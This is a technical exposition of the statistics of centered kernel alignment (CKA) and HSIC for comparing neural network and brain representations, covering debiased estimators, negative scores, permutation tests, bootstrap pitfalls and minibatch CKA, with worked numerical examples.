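The estimated HSIC of a system with itself can't be negative, so there is never a negative number under the square root. This is hard to see from Song and colleagues' formula, but clear from Székely and Rizzo's form, where the estimate is a sum of squares. The estimate can be zero, for example when all inputs are equally far apart or when all but one are identical. There is then no geometry to compare, and Székely and Rizzo set the score to 0 by convention.

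In all other cases, the formula is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so debiased CKA lies between −1 and 1. Plug-in CKA is also a cosine, but it cannot be negative because centered Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues. Deleting the diagonals removes this guarantee, so debiased CKA can be negative.

The averaging argument that gave the null baseline of plug-in CKA also works for debiased CKA. The average of L̃ over all shuffles again has equal off-diagonal cells and rows that sum to zero, but its diagonal is now zero, so every cell is zero. The null baseline of debiased CKA is therefore exactly 0 for any data and any kernel.

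### Four photographs

Two systems process the same four photographs, in this order: a dog by day, a dog by night, a truck by day and a truck by night. The first system has a single feature, x = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates dogs from trucks. The second has a single feature, y = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates day from night. The two features are uncorrelated, so plug-in CKA is 0.

The debiased score uses K₀ and L₀. The entry of K₀ is 1 for the pair of dogs and the pair of trucks, and −1 for all other pairs. Every row therefore sums to −1 and the whole matrix to −4. U-centering turns an entry of 1 into 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 4/6 = 4/3, and an entry of −1 into −1 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 4/6 = −2/3. L₀ has the same row sums, so U-centering changes its entries in the same way.

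| Pairs of photographs | K₀ | L₀ | K̃ | L̃ | K̃ × L̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, different time | 1 | −1 | 4/3 | −2/3 | −8/9 |
| Same time, different object | −1 | 1 | −2/3 | 4/3 | −8/9 |
| Both different | −1 | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 4/9 |

Each row of the table describes two pairs of photographs, which fill four cells of the matrix. The estimator divides by n(n − 3), which is also 4, so the estimated HSIC is the sum of the last column, −4/3. Summing the squares of the K̃ column gives the first system's HSIC with itself, 16/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/3, and the second system has the same value. Debiased CKA is −4/3 divided by 8/3, or −0.5.

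Song and colleagues' formula gives the same result. The cell-by-cell products add up to −4, the products of corresponding row sums add up to 4, and the product of the two totals is 16, so the estimate is (−4 + 16/6 − 4)/4 = −4/3.

### What a negative score means

One system sorts the photographs by object and the other by time of day, so a score of −0.5 doesn't mean that one is the reverse of the other. Even reversing a feature wouldn't produce a negative score, because flipping the sign of every value in x leaves all the inner products, and therefore CKA, unchanged.

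The negative sign means that the pairs of inputs one system treats as relatively similar tend to be the pairs the other treats as relatively different, more than random pairing would produce on average. In this sample, the two features have zero correlation. The same is true of two thirds of all random pairings. In the other third, the features match exactly or are exact opposites, so the squared correlation averages 1/3 over all pairings. The plug-in estimate for this sample is 0, its lowest possible value. The debiased estimate is zero when agreement equals the chance average, so it must be negative for a sample with less agreement than that.

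The effect shrinks as inputs are added. For two balanced features like these, debiased CKA is −1/(n − 2), or about −0.01 with 100 photographs. Debiased CKA can be lower when a system has more features. Suppose the second system also has a feature with values 1, −1, −1 and 1. The four photographs then lie at the corners of a square, with the dogs at opposite corners and the trucks at the other two, so each object's two photographs are as far apart as possible. Debiased CKA with the first system is −1, while plug-in CKA is still 0.

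The population HSIC cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is always below the true value. It is usually reasonable to interpret one as no sign of a relation in the data. Székely and Rizzo give a real example, in which they compare two tables of dissimilarities between maize samples. The normalized score, which has the same form as debiased CKA, was −0.27. A permutation test with 9,999 shuffles gave a p-value of 0.83, so most random pairings scored at least as high.

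The size of an ordinary negative score depends on the number of inputs, n. For unrelated systems, the standard deviation of debiased CKA is roughly √2/n, regardless of the number of features. With 100 inputs that is about 0.014, so a score of −0.01 is unremarkable. A score of −0.3 would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent draws, so it is a reason to check how the researcher chose them. The four photographs were not independent draws, because the design balanced object and time of day.

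### Why an unbiased estimator has to go below zero

An unbiased estimator of HSIC must give negative values for some samples when two systems are unrelated. The population HSIC is then 0, so the estimates must average 0 over all possible samples. Some samples will show a chance relation and give a positive estimate, so others must give a negative one. An estimator could avoid negative values only by returning 0 for every sample of unrelated data, which is impossible with a finite sample unless the data are known in advance to be unrelated.

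The U-statistic for the coin behaves the same way. When ten flips give exactly five heads, the fairest possible result, the 90 products of different flips average −0.11. Four or six heads also give a negative value. A fair coin gives a negative estimate about two times in three, but the positive estimates are larger on average, so the expected value is zero.

Replacing a negative score with 0 brings that estimate closer to the true value, which cannot be negative. But it also reintroduces bias, which matters when an analyst averages scores over layers, animals or experiments. In the example with four photographs, it would raise the average over all 24 shuffles from 0 to 1/3, the baseline of plug-in CKA. An analyst who plans to average should therefore keep the negative values. Even then, the ratio itself is somewhat biased when the systems are related.

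## Permutation tests and what few inputs can show (2007 to 2013)

To judge a debiased CKA score, we need to know how often random pairing would reach it. A score of 0.05 is higher than random pairing gives on average, but that alone is weak evidence of a relation. For systems with many features, random pairing gives 0.05 or more about 38% of the time with 10 inputs, and about once in 4,000 times with 100 inputs.

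Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, pointed out that nobody yet had a way to tell whether an estimate of HSIC was statistically significant. They tried two methods, shuffling the inputs and using a formula that approximates the result of shuffling. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea of shuffling to Fisher in 1935, who assumed one would try every possible order, and to Dwass in 1957, who studied a random selection of orders.

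### The procedure

1. Compute the score for the true pairing of X and Y.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order, leave X alone, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are m shuffled scores, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one, and call the count b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the true pairing, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses the rate of false positives they will accept, called the level, which is usually 5%. They declare a relation if the p-value is at or below the level. Gröger and colleagues use the same formula to compare neural networks.

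The computation is cheaper than it looks, because nobody has to rebuild or recenter a Gram matrix for each shuffle.

### Why false positives stay at or below the level

The permutation test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from the same distribution but not for successive frames of a video.

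Suppose the inputs are exchangeable and the two systems are unrelated. Randomly shuffling the rows of Y before the test then doesn't change the probability of any result, so the false positive rate is the same with this extra shuffle as without it. With the extra shuffle, the pairing we treat as true is itself random. Each of the test's own m shuffles reorders an already shuffled list, which gives another independent random order. We therefore have m + 1 independent random pairings of the same data, and the score of the one labeled "true" is no more likely to rank near the top than any other score.

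With 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 or less only if at most 50 of the 1,000 scores, including the true one, are at least as high as the true score. No more than 50 of the 1,000 scores can meet that condition, so the chance that the true score is one of them is at most 50 in 1,000, the 5% we chose. This holds for any similarity score, kernel, number of inputs or distribution.

In *Exact testing with random permutations*, Hemerik and Goeman (2014) show that the shuffles allowed in this proof should form a group, meaning that doing two in a row gives an allowed shuffle and every allowed shuffle can be undone by an allowed shuffle. The set of all possible shuffles is a group. Some geneticists have instead used only "balanced" shuffles, which put equal numbers from each original sample group into each new one. These do not form a group, and tests based on them give too many false positives.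 The proof also wouldn't cover a CKA test that allows only shuffles in which no input keeps its own partner, because two such shuffles in a row can bring true partners back together.

### The added one

Phipson and Smyth show that estimating the p-value as b/m, the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the observed score, makes the test too lenient. If the systems are unrelated and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. In contrast, (b + 1)/(m + 1) is at most 0.05 only when b is 0, which happens with probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

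With 1,000 shuffles and a single test, the difference is negligible, but it becomes serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes get an estimated p-value of exactly 0, which survives any correction for multiple testing. Comparing 100 brain regions with 50 network layers takes 5,000 tests, so we should expect about five such zeros under the same conditions.

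Hemerik and Goeman find a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof, but not in their recommendation. The proof treats the shuffled scores like scores from freshly simulated data. But all the shuffles reuse one data set, so their scores are not independent, and a valid proof has to use the group property.

Random shuffles can also repeat, which makes (b + 1)/(m + 1) slightly too large. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, there are only 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the true score, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. Seven or fewer inputs have at most 5,040 orders, so it is simpler to score every order. The p-value is then the share of orders, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

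### Testing with plug-in and debiased scores

Since shuffling leaves the denominator of CKA unchanged, a permutation test of CKA is a test of HSIC and gives the same p-value. The choice between plug-in and debiased scores therefore affects the test only through their numerators. With K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, some algebra on the formula for the unbiased estimator gives

n(n − 3) · HSIC_u = tr(K̄L̄) − [ n/(n − 2) ] · Σ K̄_ii L̄_ii + tr K̄ · tr L̄ / [ (n − 1)(n − 2) ]

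Here tr(K̄L̄) is the plug-in numerator. The last term is the same for every shuffle, so only the middle sum can change the ranking of the shuffles. K̄_ii is the squared distance between input i and the average input in the first system. If all inputs are equally far from the average in either system, the middle sum is constant and the two tests give identical p-values. For independent Gaussian features, the middle sum varies about √(2/n) times as much as the rest of the numerator, or 14% as much with 100 inputs, so the p-values are usually close.

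An outlier can make the plug-in and debiased tests disagree. Suppose that one of 100 images is blank, and both systems place it far from the other 99, which they represent in unrelated ways. Only one in 100 shuffles pairs the blank image with itself, so that image alone can bring the plug-in p-value down to about 0.01 or less. The debiased score barely responds to a single outlier, because U-centering turns the Gram matrix into zeros when all inputs but one are identical.

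Debiasing matters much more for estimation, because it brings the null baseline down to exactly 0.

### How far chance scores scatter

Shi and colleagues give the exact variance of debiased CKA over all shuffles, for four or more inputs:

variance = 2 / [ n(n − 3) ]

We can explain this by treating a U-centered matrix as a direction in a space with one dimension for each free entry, d = n(n − 3)/2 in all. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such directions. The squared cosines between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/d. Shuffling moves L̃ within this space, and no smaller subspace maps to itself under every shuffle, so the squared cosine averaged over all shuffles is also exactly 1/d.

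The formula contains only the number of inputs. The features and the kernel affect the shape of the distribution but not its variance.

| Inputs | Standard deviation of chance scores | Score needed at the 5% level | Population CKA that the test detects four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

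The last two columns are approximations for systems with many effective dimensions. Chance scores for these systems nearly follow a normal distribution, so the score needed is about 1.6 standard deviations.

The last column shows the test's power, its chance of detecting a relation that exists. With 20 inputs and a population CKA of 0.10, the test detects the relation only about one time in three. A score must be at least 0.13 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true value. If researchers report only their significant scores, the reported estimates will be biased upward even though they were debiased.

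### Lopsided chance scores

If each system has a single dominant dimension, chance scores have a long right tail. With one feature each, plug-in CKA is the squared correlation. Across shuffles, n times this value is distributed roughly like the square of a standard normal variable, which is usually small and occasionally large. The 5% threshold for the debiased score rises from 1.6 to 2.0 standard deviations, and the 1% threshold from 2.3 to 4.0.

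In this case, a test that assumes a normal distribution would give false positives 7% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, nearly 4% of the time at 1%, and 2% of the time at 0.1%. The permutation test avoids this error because the shuffled scores have the same long tail.

Power is also lower. With 100 inputs and one Gaussian feature per system, the test detects a population CKA of 0.036 only about half the time. The population CKA must be about 0.077 for the test to detect it four times in five.

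### The smallest possible p-value

Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, so the p-value cannot be below 1/6. The minimum is 1/24, or about 0.042, with four inputs and 1/120 with five. Ties can raise these minimums a great deal.

In the example with four photographs, one system separates dogs from trucks and the other separates day from night. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 give a debiased CKA of 1 and the other 16 give −0.5. The average is 0 and the average square is 1/2, which matches the formulas. The true pairing gives −0.5, so every order scores at least as high and the p-value is 1.

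Suppose the second system had also separated dogs from trucks. Its score would have been 1, the highest possible, but its p-value would have been 8/24, or 1/3. Swapping the two dogs, swapping the two trucks, and exchanging the dogs with the trucks all leave the grouping intact, and combining these swaps gives eight of the 24 possible orderings. Data of this form cannot give a p-value below 1/3, however many shuffles are run.

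When both systems only split n inputs into two equal categories, the number of different groupings is half the number of ways to choose n/2 of the inputs. Phipson and Smyth count the same way for two-sided comparisons of equal groups. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10 with six inputs and 1/35, or 0.029, with eight. Such a balanced experiment therefore needs at least eight inputs to reach the 5% level, even if the two systems agree perfectly.

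Ties can also cause programming errors, because rounding on a computer can make scores that are equal in theory differ slightly. If the program counts some of them as lower than the true score, the p-value comes out too small, so the program should treat scores within rounding error as equal. Ties can push the false positive rate well below the chosen level. Hemerik and Goeman describe fixing this by making a random decision when the true score lies exactly at the threshold, but they concede that two people analyzing the same data could then reach different conclusions.

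The number of shuffles also limits the p-value, which cannot fall below 1/(m + 1) with m shuffles. A researcher who runs 5,000 tests and divides the 5% significance level by 5,000 needs p-values of 0.00001 or less, which require at least 99,999 shuffles per test.

### Approximations that avoid shuffling

Gretton and colleagues' formula uses the plug-in estimate of HSIC. With many inputs and no relation, n times the estimate follows a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. The weights depend on the data and are hard to find, so Gretton and colleagues substitute a gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves with two parameters. They choose the curve that matches the mean and variance of the estimate:

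shape = mean² / variance, scale = variance / mean

Both can be estimated from the Gram matrices at about the cost of HSIC itself.

In their main experiment, they took two independent variables and rotated the plane the variables span, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated. They then added up to three dimensions of noise to each variable and scrambled the dimensions with random rotations. They compared the gamma formula with 200 shuffles, using 128 to 2,048 inputs, a Gaussian kernel and 500 repetitions. The two methods performed identically, and the formula took about a hundredth of the time. An older test, which divides the space into cells and counts the points in each, never detected the dependence when each variable had four dimensions, even with 2,048 inputs.

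Those data had at most four features per system, so the experiment is a poor guide to network layers with thousands. The test's formula for the mean also gives a value too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. This is harmless with a few features, where the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. But with 100 inputs and 1,000 independent features per system, plug-in CKA has a null baseline of 0.91 and a standard deviation over shuffles of only about 0.0013. The 1% error in the mean is then about seven standard deviations, enough to make the test miss many real relations. Using the exact permutation mean removes this error.

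For the RV coefficient, better-matched curves are available. Josse, Pagès and Husson (2008), in *Testing the significance of the RV coefficient*, compared several approximations to its permutation distribution on simulated data and a sensory study. Josse and Holmes single out the Pearson type III approximation for its quality. This gamma-type curve matches the skewness as well as the mean and variance, using exact moment formulas derived by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues. *Distance-based analysis of variance* (2012) uses the same curve in genome-wide studies, where shuffling for every genetic marker would take too long, and states that it requires more than six samples. Older tests based on large-sample theory are less suitable for small experiments because, according to Josse and Holmes, their false positive rates are accurate only above about 300 inputs.

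*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* goes one step further and uses four moments, though with random rotations in place of shuffles. It starts with the normal threshold u (1.645 at the 5% level) and corrects it for the skewness A and the excess kurtosis Γ, a measure of how heavy the tails are:

threshold = u + (A/6)(u² − 1) + (Γ/24)(u³ − 3u) − (A²/36)(2u³ − 5u)

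The most skewed case has one feature per system and many inputs, where A is 2.83 and Γ is 12. At the 5% level, the corrected threshold is 2.06 standard deviations and the exact one is 2.01. At the 1% level, the corrected threshold is 4.2 and the exact one is 4.0. The correction is accurate enough for most purposes and slightly conservative.

### The t-test for many features

All these approximations fit a curve to the data at hand. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, found a case in which the same curve works for all data. They studied distance correlation, a relative of CKA that uses ordinary distances instead of squared ones. Uncorrected distance correlation has the same bias as uncorrected CKA. In their example with 30 inputs and unrelated data, it rose from 0.43 with one feature to 0.9999 with 16,384.

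Their corrected score, which we can call R, has the same form as debiased CKA. They convert it to

T = √(ν − 1) · R / √(1 − R²), where ν = n(n − 3)/2

They prove that if the systems are unrelated and the number of features grows without limit in both, T follows Student's t distribution with ν − 1 degrees of freedom. The number of inputs stays fixed and can be as low as four. With ten or more inputs, the distribution is close to normal.

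An inner product over many features is a sum of many small terms, so each entry of the Gram matrix is approximately normal. The pairs of inputs then behave like ν independent observations, and R behaves like an ordinary correlation computed from them. The same argument applies to linear debiased CKA.

Székely and Rizzo tried the test with 30 inputs and 30 independent features per system. In 1,000 simulations with unrelated data, it gave false positives 4.6% of the time at the 5% level and 10.0% at the 10% level. When they made Y equal to X plus noise with twice the variance, the test detected the relation every time.

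The proof assumes that the features are independent and identically distributed, or at least exchangeable. Székely and Rizzo remark that weaker conditions suffice, as long as sums over features become approximately normal. A network layer can violate even these weaker conditions. If one direction holds most of the variance in both systems, the chance scores have a long right tail however many units we record, and the t-test gives too many false positives. The four photographs are an extreme case, in which a score of 1 makes T infinite and the t-test's p-value 0, although the exact permutation p-value is 1/3.

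The proof also shows a weakness that the t-test shares with the permutation test. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) show that when both systems have very many features, the sample HSIC is approximately proportional to the sum of squared covariances between individual features, so it responds only to linear relations, even if the kernel is nonlinear. If the relation is purely nonlinear, the t-test in the limit rejects no more often than its chosen significance level. Gretton and colleagues detected dependence between uncorrelated variables in data with few dimensions, and we cannot assume that a Gaussian kernel will do the same for 4,000 units and 200 images.

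### Confidence intervals and duplicate inputs

A permutation test does not give a margin of error for a score, because shuffling shows how scores vary when the two systems are unrelated. Gretton and colleagues show that when the systems are related, the spread of HSIC estimates is proportional to 1/√n rather than 1/n. The standard deviations in the table above are therefore not error bars for related systems.

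Error bars usually come from the bootstrap. We draw n inputs at random from the n we have, putting each one back before the next draw, and recompute the score. We repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, resample stimuli in this way so that conclusions about brain models extend to new stimuli. They cannot average over individual stimuli because a single stimulus has no geometry to compare.

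Resampling causes a problem for CKA because a resample contains duplicates. With 100 inputs, a typical resample has about 63 different ones. Two copies of the same input are perfectly similar in both systems. Their similarity is as large as a diagonal entry but appears off the diagonal, where the unbiased estimator does not remove it.

Bootstrap resampling treats the n recorded inputs as the whole population, and the HSIC of that population is tr(KHLH)/n², which is the plug-in estimate. An unbiased estimator must therefore average to the plug-in value over the resamples, which brings back the full plug-in bias. With 100 inputs and 1,000 features of unrelated noise, debiased CKA is near 0, but its bootstrap values cluster around 0.91, so the resulting interval would exclude the debiased score. Resampling the plug-in score is no better, since it moves from 0.91 to about 0.95.

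One remedy is to leave out every term that compares two copies of the same input, but the fast formula for HSIC_u no longer applies. Another is to draw subsets without replacement. If each subset contains half the inputs, its score varies around the full-sample score by about as much as the full-sample score would vary between experiments. This works for clearly related systems but not when the score is close to zero, because the variation there follows a different distribution.

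Schütt and colleagues report two further problems with the bootstrap in brain studies. Resampling subjects and stimuli together counts the measurement noise three times, so they correct the estimate by combining the variances from three separate bootstraps. Resampling subjects also gave too many false positives with fewer than 20 subjects.

### What a significant result means

If the inputs are exchangeable, a small p-value is evidence that the responses of the two systems depend on each other. It doesn't show what they share or that the relation is strong. If two vision systems agreed only about which photographs are bright, the test would reject independence just as firmly as if they agreed about the objects. The significance level holds only for a score chosen in advance, so picking the best of many layers requires a further correction.

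A permutation test can reject independence even when the population CKA is zero, because independence is a stronger condition. Suppose that each system has one feature, half the images are blank, and neither system responds to a blank image. Their responses to the other images are independent and average zero. The population linear CKA is then 0, but a permutation test of plug-in CKA at the 5% level rejects about 17% of the time, because neither system responds to the blank images and shuffling destroys that match. The rejection is correct, since the systems are not independent, but it is not evidence of linear similarity.

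A large p-value can mean that there is no relation or that there are too few inputs to detect one. With 10 inputs, the test fails to detect even a population CKA of 0.3 nearly half the time. A debiased score with an error bar is more informative then, because it shows which CKA values are consistent with the data.

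## CKA enters deep learning: the debiased version and minibatches (2019 to 2021)

When Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA into deep learning in 2019, researchers were comparing networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of features in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the features does not change the result. This seems like an advantage, because the next layer of a network could undo such a transformation.

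Kornblith and colleagues proved that invariance to invertible linear transformations makes a similarity score useless when there are at least as many features as inputs. Suppose a trained network has at least 100 features and its responses to 100 photographs are linearly independent. Some invertible linear transformation will map those responses onto any other 100 linearly independent points in the same space, including random ones. An invariant score must therefore give the network and the random points the same value.

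CKA is invariant only to rotations and overall scaling, so the proof does not apply to it. In their main test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on how the correlations are summarized. HSIC, which lacks CKA's normalization, reached only 22.2%, so the normalization accounts for much of CKA's accuracy. The methods differed much less on Transformers, the architecture behind language models, where all of them did reasonably well.

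### Where the claim needs qualifying

Algebraically, CKA does stay informative with more features than inputs, because its value can still differ between representations. But the plug-in estimate has a milder form of the same problem, as a formula in Kornblith and colleagues' paper shows. If one system has p features and the other has q, with p no larger than q, the mean squared canonical correlation equals √(q/p) times the CKA computed after transforming each system's features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

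That transformation raises the effective dimensions to p and q, the highest they can be. The null baseline of CKA is then √(pq)/(n − 1), and multiplying by √(q/p) gives a baseline for CCA of

q / (n − 1)

With 100 inputs, this reaches 1 at 99 features. Unrelated data then have a perfect score, and so does everything else.

CKA skips the transformation, so its baseline can be much lower. In the earlier example of two layers with 4,096 features and 200 inputs, CCA would always be 1, while plug-in CKA has a baseline of 0.09 if the effective dimension is low. With independent features, the CKA baseline is 0.95, almost as high as CCA's.

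The layer-matching test could not have revealed this because it used the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. With that many inputs, even an effective dimension of 500 in both layers gives a baseline of only 0.01. The test's 99.3% accuracy is good evidence that CKA works with tens of thousands of inputs, but weak evidence about an experiment with 200.

### The debiased option

The equations in the 2019 paper use the plug-in estimate, but the accompanying notebook, Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019), can also compute debiased CKA. It uses Székely and Rizzo's version of the algebra, which, according to a comment in the code, seems to be more numerically stable than Song and colleagues' version. The debiased option is off by default, so the function returns the plug-in score when given only two Gram matrices. Some later papers, such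 as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), use the debiased score throughout their main text.

The notebook's example has 100 inputs and 10 features. X is Gaussian noise, and Y is X plus independent noise of equal variance. Plug-in CKA is 0.558 and debiased CKA is 0.513. The notebook doesn't give the population CKA, but it is 0.5, because each feature of Y has a squared correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in X and is uncorrelated with the others. By the formula for a shared signal, the plug-in score should average about 0.545, so its expected bias is about 0.045. Debiasing lowered the score by about that amount, and the remaining error of 0.013 is within the ordinary scatter of about 0.02 for 100 inputs.

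Next to the option is a short warning: "CKA may still be biased."

### Why a ratio of unbiased estimates is biased

Dividing by an unbiased estimate can give a biased result. Suppose the true value of a denominator is 4, and an unbiased estimator returns 2 half the time and 6 the other half. The estimates average 4, but their reciprocals average 1/3 rather than 1/4, because an underestimate raises the reciprocal more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. CKA divides by the square root of the product of two such estimates, which are also correlated with the numerator, so its bias can be positive or negative.

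Xiong and colleagues prove that no other formula can get rid of the problem for all data. Their proof varies which neurons an experimenter happens to record, but the same argument works for sampled inputs. Suppose there are three kinds of photograph. Both systems respond to a dog, only the first responds to a truck, and neither responds to a teapot. Every response has size 1. Dogs and teapots each turn up with probability a, and trucks with probability 1 − 2a. The population CKA is then

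a² / (1 − a)²

The probability of any series of n photographs is a product of n factors, each equal to a or 1 − 2a. The average of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in a. The population CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal it over a whole range of values of a.

For related systems, the remaining bias is of order 1/n. The plug-in bias also shrinks as 1/n for a fixed set of features, so the order alone doesn't tell us which is worse. What differs is the effect of adding features. In the shared-signal model with d independent Gaussian features per system and a population CKA of c, expanding the ratio to second order gives

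bias of debiased CKA ≈ −2c(1 − c) / (dn)

In the same model, the plug-in score has a bias of about (1 − c)d/(n + d), which grows with d. In the notebook's example, the bias is 0.045 for the plug-in score and −0.0005 for the debiased score. The debiased score also has no bias at either end of the scale. It equals 1 in every sample when the systems are identical, and it averages 0, the null baseline, when they are unrelated and the inputs are exchangeable.

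With one feature per system and 20 inputs, estimates of a population CKA of 0.5 are about 0.025 too low on average. This bias is too small to notice in a single score, because single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16. Averaging about 40 scores, from different animals for example, reduces the scatter to the size of the bias, but averaging more scores does not reduce the bias itself. The bias also matters when comparing scores from experiments with very different numbers of inputs, and when a few unusual inputs account for most of the variance. In that last case, the approximation above greatly underestimates the bias.

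Xiong and colleagues avoid the ratio by studying the squared distance between two centered kernels, HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L). Because this distance only adds and subtracts HSIC terms, it has an unbiased estimator. In their comparisons of monkey brain areas and networks, it recovered the ordering of the pairs from small samples better than CKA did. However, it depends on scale, so doubling all the responses in one system changes the result. When comparing a network with a brain recording, whose responses are measured in unrelated units, I expect most people to keep the ratio and accept the small bias.

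### Minibatch CKA

Memory is a more practical obstacle. The Gram matrix of 50,000 inputs has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 gigabytes in single precision. The features can also take a lot of memory. A convolutional layer with 160 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 163,840 features, so its responses to 10,000 photographs take 6.6 gigabytes. A deep network may have more than a hundred layers.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, wanted to compare every layer of such networks with every other layer. They split the inputs into small random batches, computed the unbiased HSIC estimates in each batch, and averaged over batches before dividing:

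minibatch CKA = mean of HSIC_u(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √( mean of HSIC_u(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · mean of HSIC_u(Lᵢ, Lᵢ) )

Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the Gram matrices of batch i, and all three means run over the same batches. Memory only has to hold one batch at a time. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times, dividing it into different batches each time.

"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" uses the unbiased HSIC estimator so that minibatch CKA does not depend on the batch size. It supports this with a proof, not an experiment with different batch sizes. The unbiased estimate for the full data set is an average over all ordered sets of four distinct inputs, and the estimate for a batch is the same average over the sets inside that batch. With random batches, every set of four is equally likely to end up together, so the batch estimates average to the full estimate.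 As the number of passes grows, each HSIC term converges to its value for the full data set, and minibatch CKA therefore converges to the debiased CKA of the full data set.

This argument requires random batches. If a data set lists all the dogs and then all the trucks, batches taken in that order contain almost no pairs of a dog and a truck, so the score almost entirely reflects how the systems arrange dogs relative to other dogs and trucks relative to other trucks.

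With this method, Nguyen and colleagues found that wide or deep networks contain long runs of very similar layers. The similarity is real, not inflated by the number of features in wide layers, because one direction holds most of the variance in these layers. Their effective dimension is therefore close to 1, where the null baseline is lowest. Removing that direction nearly eliminated the pattern. However, corresponding layers were highly dissimilar between networks trained from different starting points.

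### Two mistakes in averaging

It is easy to write a program that looks like minibatch CKA and gives a wrong answer.

One mistake is to average plug-in HSIC estimates over minibatches. Each estimate has the bias of a small sample, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose two unrelated systems each have 2,048 independent Gaussian features. With batches of 64 inputs, the formula for noise gives a CKA of 2,048/(64 + 2,048), or about 0.97, however many batches we average. A single plug-in calculation on 6,400 inputs would give about 0.24, which is still biased but much less so.

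The other mistake is to compute CKA in every batch and average the scores. With plug-in scores, this again gives 0.97 for unrelated data. With debiased scores, the average is correctly 0, which makes the error harder to spot. But each debiased score is still a ratio whose bias depends on the batch size b, and averaging doesn't remove that bias either.

For well-behaved data the error is small. In the Gaussian model with one feature per system and a population CKA of 0.5, batches of 64 give an average about 0.008 too low. But suppose that one photograph in 100 is blank, and that each system places all blank photographs at one point very far from the rest, which the two systems represent in unrelated ways. The population CKA is close to 1 because the blank photographs account for nearly all the variance. A batch of 64 contains no blank photograph 53% of the time and exactly one 34% of the time.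 In both cases the debiased score averages about 0, because the systems' agreement about blank photographs affects the score only when a batch contains at least two. The remaining 13% of batches score close to 1, so the average over all batches is about 0.13.

Averaging the numerator and the denominator over batches before dividing avoids this. Batches with two or more blank photographs contribute very large values to both, the other batches contribute almost nothing to either, and the ratio is close to 1. In *MiniWAM*, a paper on robot control that uses CKA to compare visual features, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that they never average separately normalized batch scores.

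### The cost in variance

Minibatch CKA uses only pairs of inputs from the same batch. With 6,400 inputs in batches of 64, one pass covers about 1% of all pairs.

For unrelated data, we can work out the cost from the variance over shuffles that Shi and colleagues give. Scale the two systems so that the HSIC of each with itself is 1. The estimate from one batch of b inputs then has a variance of about 2/[b(b − 3)]. There are N/b separate batches for N inputs, and averaging them divides the variance by N/b:

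variance with batches ≈ 2 / [N(b − 3)]

variance with all inputs together ≈ 2 / [N(N − 3)]

The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √[(N − 3)/(b − 3)], or roughly √(N/b). For 6,400 inputs in batches of 64, the factor is about 10.

Further passes help because each new random division puts new pairs of examples in the same minibatch. Given the data, the passes are independent and each has the full-data estimate as its expected value, so averaging them makes the extra variance inversely proportional to the number of passes.

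| 6,400 unrelated inputs | Pairs compared, including repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 64, 1 pass | 0.2 million | 0.0023 |
| Batches of 64, 10 passes | 2 million | 0.0007 |
| Batches of 64, 100 passes | 20 million | 0.0003 |
| All inputs together | 20 million | 0.0002 |

After 100 passes, we have compared about as many pairs as the full Gram matrix contains, but the standard error is still 1.4 times as large as it would be with every pair, because some pairs came up repeatedly and others never did. Minibatches save memory, but matching the precision of the full calculation takes at least as much arithmetic.

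An error of 0.002 is harmless in most studies. Nguyen and colleagues' settings, applied to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, give an error of about 0.0003 for unrelated layers. The loss of precision is more serious with small batches. For 1,000 inputs in batches of 16, one pass has a standard error of 0.012, compared with 0.0014 for the full matrix, so a test based on one pass would miss weak relations that a test on the full matrix could detect.

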